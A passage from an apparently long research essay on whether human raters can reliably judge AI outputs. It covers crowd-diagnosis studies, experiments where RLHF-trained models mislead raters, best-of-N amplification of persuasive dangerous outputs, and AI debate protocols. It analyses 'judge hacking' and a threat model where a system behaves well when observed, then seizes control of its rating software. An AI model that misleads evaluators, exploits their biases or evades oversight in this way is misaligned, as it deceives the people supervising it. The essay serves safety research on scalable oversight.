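Pooling also helped in other studies. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' separate decisions on whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. A majority rule recalled more of the patients who had cancer than single radiologists did, and made fewer errors. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used cases that doctors and medical students had solved online.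 Groups as small as two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) report a gain for general practitioners too, using simulated groups.

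These results are all averages, so a majority can still be wrong on particular cases. Groups of eight non-experts misdiagnosed nearly a third of the skin lesions. Diagnosis also has an advantage over comparisons because it offers many possible answers. Mistaken doctors may choose different wrong diagnoses, so the right one can get the most votes without a majority. When there are only two options, every mistaken evaluator votes for the same one.

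The scoring rule can also help a group reach the right answer. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes 1,333 cases that ten people each diagnosed independently. Under one of its scoring rules, a diagnosis gets 1 point from each person who lists it first, half a point from each who lists it second, a third of a point from each who lists it third, and so on. Suppose four of the ten people list the right diagnosis first. Three others list one wrong diagnosis first, the last three list a different wrong one first, and all six list the right diagnosis second. The right diagnosis scores 4 + 3 = 7. Each wrong diagnosis scores at most 6, with 3 points from the people who list it first, at most 2 from the four who were right, and at most 1 from the three who prefer the other wrong diagnosis. The right diagnosis therefore wins even though six of the ten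 people had a wrong first choice.

The doctors and the bettors differ mostly in whether their errors have a common cause. The bettors all saw the same tempting wrong answer, so asking more of them added more votes for it. Doctors more often miss different things, so a second doctor can catch what the first one missed. *Making better decisions in groups* attributes the success of majority rule to the reliability of the information behind each opinion. Doctors have usually trained to interpret that information, although a rare disease that looks like a common one could presumably fool most of them at once.

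A group can also become more accurate by including members who make different kinds of errors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that the most accurate groups combined doctors with AI systems. This doesn't help a developer who wants humans to check an AI system, because the group's judgement would then depend partly on the system being checked.

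### People judging AI answers

When an AI system writes a tempting wrong answer, its evaluators may share the mistake, as the bettors did. Two results from 2024 give different impressions of how well people cope with such answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges who followed the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to check a model's answers. RLHF didn't make the answers correct more often, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on reading questions and by 18 on programming tasks.

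The judges in a debate have no particular reason to favour either side. In ordinary use, however, a person usually knows what the AI system has answered and that the system is right most of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the correct answers.

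For each question, people first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with a warning that it was usually but not always correct. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. People without the list of suggested questions were right 74% of the time and people with it 73%, so they would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers. The research also made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding nothing that contradicted the answer as confirmation, including one participant who concluded that the AI was right because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The lists didn't help much because,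 for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An average of 74% is consistent with quite different patterns of accuracy. If people accepted 90% of GPT-4's correct answers, they must have been right only about 26% of the time on the other twelve questions. If they accepted 82%, they must have been right about half the time on those twelve.

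In a longer version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment that allows a more direct calculation. Each of 192 people answered four questions from the same fields, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation, but the model by itself was right 75% of the time.

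The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three. The model was therefore right in 576 cases and wrong in 192. People ended up with the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model was right and in 72 (38%) of those where it was wrong.

This is strong evidence against the assumption for these people under these conditions. If the population were more often right than wrong on every question, its average accuracy would exceed one half on any subset of the questions, including those the model got wrong. If at least half the population had been right on each of those, a count as low as 72 would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The 71% average alone would have seemed to support the assumption.

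People caught an error in only some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. A few people clicked the right answer by accident, or learned nothing useful and guessed correctly. Only 40 of the 192 cases, about a fifth, involved people drawing contradictions out of the model, piecing together the right answer from what it told them, or both.

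Half of the 192 participants had also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before the conversation. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Reading the arguments didn't clearly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without.

People can also look like good judges of a system because they know things it doesn't. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that conversations averaged 4.5 turns when people ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They suggest that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. The difference may also arise because harder questions lead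 to longer conversations. Trusting the model except where they know the answer works while people know some answers that the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to check the model on anything else, and the benefit shrinks as models improve.

Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, supports this reading. It found that people and AI systems together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the system. When the system was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the system's own answer.

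Debate may still do better than these simple methods. But most evidence for it comes from comparisons with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, which makes trusting the adviser a poor strategy. A model that chooses its own answer and is usually right is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with the plain answer of a leading model. Their experiments used models from 2023, non-expert judges and only two possible answers, so stronger methods might succeed where these failed.

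Raters have other weaknesses that don't depend on how often the system is right. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive text. Cheng and colleagues tested flattery in experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Participants rated replies that took their side higher in quality, although those replies made them less willing to repair the conflict. Whether those ratings were mistakes depends on the standard. They are correct by definition if the standard is what raters prefer, but many of the raters might revise them after hearing from the other person in the conflict.

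### Testing the assumption where the truth is unknown

All these experiments needed an answer key. Developers usually don't have one, but they can test the assumption in three partial ways.

A developer can test the assumption on comparisons that ordinary evaluators find hard but experts can settle. One comparison on which most of the population is clearly wrong refutes the assumption, but no number of successes proves it. If a developer picks 300 such comparisons at random and the majority is right on every one, the developer can be 95% confident that the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of comparisons of that kind. In a million comparisons, nearly 10,000 verdicts could still be wrong. With an edge of 0.1, establishing the 300 majority verdicts reliably would take 230 votes each, or 69,000 in total, which is more than the whole dataset that Stiennon and colleagues published.

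Choosing comparisons at random is also an inefficient way to find failures. Simmons and colleagues found failures by starting with a known bias and building comparisons that would expose it. A developer could do the same by writing pairs in which the worse answer is longer, more confident or more flattering. The developer would learn little about how common such failures are, and nothing about comparisons that even experts can't settle.

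In those cases, a developer can check the majority's answer without knowing the right one by asking the same question again under better conditions. For example, one sample of evaluators judges two summaries in a minute, and another gets an hour, the full report and help with the technical terms. If the two majorities disagree, at least one of them is wrong, probably the hurried one.

Agreement between the two majorities is much weaker evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, online research raised the average probability that people gave to the right answer. But on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, it made them more confident in the wrong answer. A developer who used 20 minutes of research as the test would therefore have mistaken this added confidence for confirmation.

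Extra time seems more useful when it comes with something that could change an evaluator's mind. A developer might hide the AI system's own verdict from the second group, or give them the best case for each side. People who had read both arguments did better, which offers some support for this. It would also make sense to test any such procedure first on questions with known answers, to see whether it corrects wrong majorities or only makes them more certain.

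The third approach uses nothing except the votes. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the observation that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, whereas two who agree could have any accuracy at all. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 comparisons and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is right. On the other 70, they are right together or wrong together. If they are right together on x comparisons, their right answers add up to

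2x + 30, with x between 0 and 70

The total number of right answers is at most 170, so they can't each be right 90% of the time, which would take 180. If they had agreed on all 100 comparisons, the total could have been anything from 0 to 200.

Corrada-Emmanuel extends this reasoning to larger panels with linear programming, a standard way of finding the limits that constraints put on unknown quantities. He uses it to build alarms for language models that grade other models' work. An alarm goes off when the pattern of disagreement proves that at least one grader is below the accuracy the user set. It works without knowing the right answers or assuming that errors are independent.

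Such an alarm can't test the per-comparison majority assumption on comparisons that share no options. Whatever the votes are, some possible answer key matches every majority verdict. A contradiction is possible only when comparisons share options, because then the verdicts can form a cycle.

An edge floor is easier to refute than the assumption that the population is more often right than wrong. A floor of 0.2 requires at least 70% of the population to be right on every comparison. If the population splits 60–40 on one of them, then either 60% or 40% are right, and the floor fails either way. So a developer can sometimes disprove the floor without knowing any answers, although the same votes would not disprove the weaker assumption.

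Inferring that people are right because they agree requires further assumptions. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) uses simulations and analytical arguments to show that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate, provided that their estimates are independent and unbiased. The inference would fail for the football fans, who agreed about favourites but were biased.

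Stinson and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much a developer can still learn from patterns in the answers. They fitted a statistical model of the raters to the probability judgements without using information about which claims were true. The model judged about 83% of the claims correctly, compared with nearly 70% for the majority. It must therefore have disagreed with the majority on at least 13% of the claims, and a developer could send claims like those to experts first. But the model was overconfident because it treated the ratings as independent when they weren't. If many people had picked up the same false belief from the same place, it would count each of their ratings as separate evidence.

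## What happens when an AI system chooses what the group is asked to judge?

In all the experiments and tests so far, somebody other than the AI system picked the questions. During training, the system writes the options itself and earns a high reward for whatever the group rates highest. If the group overrates certain bad outputs, training moves the system towards them.

A very small number of such outputs is enough. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of a model's summaries are sound. The other one contains a dangerous mistake, but it is so persuasive that a majority prefers it to every sound summary. A developer draws N summaries and keeps the top-rated one. The chance that it is dangerous is

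1 − 0.999ᴺ

| Summaries drawn | Chance that the top-rated one is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one sound summary and one dangerous one, so a majority that is wrong only on these pairs is right 99.8% of the time. A test on 300 random pairs would miss the problem altogether 55% of the time.

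Reinforcement learning makes the same selection more gradually. Suppose the sound summaries all have the same reward and 60% of evaluators prefer a dangerous summary to a sound one, so the dangerous summary's Bradley–Terry reward is 0.41 higher. By the earlier formula for training with a penalty of weight λ, the trained model writes a dangerous summary 0.2% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 77% of the time when λ is 0.05.

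The per-comparison majority assumption, if true, would prevent this failure. Every sound summary would beat the dangerous one, so the top-rated summary would be the best of those drawn, provided the developer measured the majority verdicts correctly. It wouldn't matter how the comparisons were chosen, because the assumption covers all of them. High average accuracy does not rule out the failure, because it is an average over one mix of comparisons, and training changes the mix.

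But the assumption is hardest to believe for outputs that training has selected because they appeal to evaluators. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect training on human approval to concentrate a system's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the exploitation of judges' biases "judge hacking".

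### How wrong can a reward be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an extreme version of the objection in *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so the best explanation of their answers also predicts their errors. If a system learned to predict the ratings perfectly and then maximised them, he claims, the raters would die. Better learning wouldn't help, because the errors are in the ratings. He thinks nobody is on course to solve the difficulties on his list in time, on a first attempt that has to succeed, though he doesn't claim they are impossible to solve in principle.

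In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli accepts that ratings will be biased, but asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic when it might only lose us some value. The other speaker answers that "bias" suggests the data are nearly right, whereas in many situations ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want. This speaker thinks an approximate reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere.

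A short calculation supports this answer. Suppose every rating is within c of an output's true quality. The top-rated output has a rating at least as high as the best output's, and each of the two ratings can be off by at most c. Therefore

quality of the top-rated output ≥ quality of the best output − 2c

however many outputs the developer searches through. A small average error guarantees nothing of the kind. If people overrate one summary in 1,000 by 100 points and rate the others perfectly, the average error is only a tenth of a point, but a wide enough search will still find the overrated one.

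The same reasoning suggests that safety doesn't require the majority to be right on every comparison. If two summaries are almost equally good, a wrong majority does little harm. A developer mainly needs the majority to be right when one option is much worse than the other. But the majority must be right on every comparison of that kind, including those that only a highly trained system would produce.

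Eli, not fully persuaded, suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy people might define the idea of happiness well enough to prevent a terrible mistake. The other speaker replies that a system could learn what happiness is and still pursue high ratings, because wherever happiness and high ratings differ in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. After training, such a system might take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals.

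Eli objects that raters would punish this behaviour if they saw it in a simulation. The other speaker answers that a system with an accurate model of its training would predict that punishment and hold back in the simulation, but that outside the simulation, seizing control of the ratings would produce excellent ratings. Eli still thinks that a system might learn simple values, such as not hurting people, before it could model its raters, and might then keep those values.

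This part of the dispute, about what goals an AI system would acquire, is much harder to settle than the arithmetic above. The 63% figure requires only that a developer selects outputs by their ratings and that people overrate some bad ones, whether or not the system has goals.

One commenter points out that hard selection on a flawed rating can still give excellent results. If a rating is true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow normal curves of equal width, then on average half of any output's lead in the ratings is real quality, however hard the developer selects. If the errors vary more widely than quality does, the real share is smaller but not zero. The dangerous summaries are a different case because the ones people overrate are the bad ones, so the errors aren't independent of quality. Another commenter doubts that quality and error are independent in general,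 because a system can find outputs whose ratings have little to do with their quality. The first commenter agrees that independence is probably the weakest part of the analysis.

### Debate with noisy judges

When people would get a comparison wrong, they can be asked an easier question instead. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the polished bridge summary is accurate. Her opponent, Bob, can point to the sentence that makes the closure conditional, and an evaluator only has to check that sentence against the report. Most people would presumably get this right, even though 60% of them chose the wrong summary.

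Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, work out how much human judgement this takes. One of their examples is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to check every draft. In the simplest version of their method, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Every step of a sound argument passes, and an honest Bob can find a faulty step in an unsound one by working through it. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

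That version assumes that each question has one fixed human answer. For questions on which people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a judgement as the answer of a randomly drawn person, which is also how the edge works. The debate then goes as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the share of people who would answer yes. She might say that 75% would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
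2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number, so neither can control the result alone. If the result is no higher than Alice's share, the answer at that step is yes.
3. If Bob thinks that Alice's share is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people on that step. Alice wins if the measured share is close enough to hers.
4. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

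The method works only if small errors in the shares don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number K. If every share changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. An average of many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a question such as whether an odd number of people said yes doesn't, because one person can reverse the answer.

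Under this condition, they prove that the debater with the right answer can win at least 60% of the time, whatever the other debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure. By the bound for independent votes, 230 debates are enough to reach 99%.

The number of people the judge must poll grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol still needs about 20 million answers, because it checks Alice's share to within 1/600. The constants suit the proof more than any practical use, but the number of answers needed to measure a small difference still grows as 1/γ², as before.

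The theorem also defines the correct conclusion as the one that would probably result if somebody carried out the whole argument and asked people at every step. If 60% of people overlook a flaw, an honest Alice has to report that 60% would overlook it.

The condition on K gives some protection against bias. Suppose that K = 1 and that the full argument would reach the truth more than two thirds of the time with unbiased people. If bias shifts every share by no more than 16 percentage points, the argument still reaches the truth more than half the time. But as with the reward, people have to be nearly right on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong on some questions.

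### Arguments that nobody can check

Writing out a whole argument can be impractical. For a large computer program, for example, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works. It would take less work to split a claim into a few subclaims, pick one to dispute, split that one, and continue until a person can judge what remains. But a dishonest Alice can split an easy question into subclaims that nobody can check.

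For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he can't tell which one to dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false subclaim to giving a probability for each subclaim. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue from that subclaim until a person judges the last claim directly. Alice also earns rewards for correctly predicting how Bob's new probabilities will conflict with his earlier ones.

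Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, her expected gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

If she says it is too high, her expected gain is also zero. She can't profit from a flaw that she can't find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without doing vastly more work than she does. The bound on his work is less reassuring in practice because it includes a factor of 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims Alice makes at a time. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a million.

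For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities change the main conclusion even less. If her arguments can tolerate errors of one percentage point, and she can answer all the subclaims correctly, the theorem implies that training should lead her to the right answer on more than 96% of questions. (This assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob responds to it.)

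Many good arguments aren't stable. Suppose a conclusion requires ten steps to be right, and all ten are certain. If Bob instead gives each step a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to about 90%. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a shorter account of the protocol. In the comments on it, Beth Barnes, who first described the problem of uncheckable arguments, notes that requiring stability rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct. She also thinks the protocol fails to solve her original examples.

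An honest Alice can make an argument stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and going with the majority. If three pieces are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If Bob puts each at 89% instead, the majority's accuracy falls only to 96.6%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to evidence instead of voters, and it requires independence for the same reason.

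Without stability, Alice may lose even when she is honest, but she still gains little by being dishonest. But when the argument relies on a majority of pieces of evidence, safety depends on whether those pieces are independent. Human answers can't establish that they are, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge would establish it.

### Correlated errors

Suppose ten studies each conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false in a way that makes every study wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example and argue that no existing protocol handles correlated errors satisfactorily. They list three sources of correlation: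 AI systems share training data and methods, studies share assumptions, and human reviewers share biases.

Dependence between studies can also be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Checking studies in pairs would miss this kind of dependence.

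Debate theory mostly leaves this problem out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represents human judgement as a function with one fixed answer to each question. Bowkis and colleagues write that current protocols also assume a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, but that experts will still disagree about some of them. Splitting up a hard question helps if its parts are easier to judge, and nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

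The commenter Charlie Steiner asks Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if people share a bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which ones to pursue, so she can choose ones that people misjudge. Bob could predict people's biased answers and report those. But these answers may contradict one another, and then Alice could catch him either disagreeing with people or being inconsistent.

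Irving accepts that this is a serious problem. He describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation that would ask people about every part of an argument. If people are biased, the full computation may give a wrong answer, and a perfect shortcut would reproduce it. He cites safety research as a worrying case, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. He also suggests that some protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error.

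### Allowing for errors in unknown places

One such protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but no one knows which ones. This is weaker than assuming that the majority is right on every comparison, and it means we can't trust any particular verdict.

In this protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses which human answers to treat as mistaken. He picks a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

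Bob's rule could be far too long to write down, so the developer can instead save a copy of Bob just after he sees the main question. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the copy says whether Bob may overrule that answer, and the developer then resets the copy so that it can't adapt to the debate. The developer can check whether the copy lets Bob overrule too many answers by asking it about a random sample of questions. The weakness is that the copy may have to work out its whole strategy before the debate begins.

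The fraction ε also has to refer to some set of questions, which could be the ones people ordinarily answer or the ones trained debaters put to them. People might be wrong on only one ordinary question in 1,000 and still be wrong on most of the questions in a debate, if the debaters have learned to ask about what people misjudge.

A limit on how much debate changes the mix of questions would help. If people are wrong on a fraction ε of the original mix, and no question becomes more than M times as common, then they are wrong on at most a fraction Mε of the new mix. Choosing the top-rated of 1,000 summaries can make an output up to 1,000 times as common, so even if only one summary in 1,000 is dangerous to begin with, every chosen summary could be dangerous.

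Ordinary questions cause a second difficulty. Suppose there are a million of them, all equally common, and ε is 0.001. Bob may then overrule the answers to 1,000. If Alice's argument about the bridge uses only 50 questions, he can overrule all 50 answers and win, however good her argument is. One sceptic makes the same point about computer programs, arguing that the questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs.

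Measuring ε on the debate's own questions avoids this, but makes the assumption harder to believe. If debates about the bridge use those 50 questions equally often, each makes up 2% of the total, so Bob can't overrule any of them when ε is 0.001. The assumption then implies that people are right on all 50, even though the debaters chose them. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but that doesn't show how often people answer them correctly.

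The same sceptic asks how anyone could set ε without an answer key. One reply is to give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with much more time. This could reveal some errors, though it would miss any that the experts share. The other reply is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This would show the developer how much human error the work can tolerate, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.
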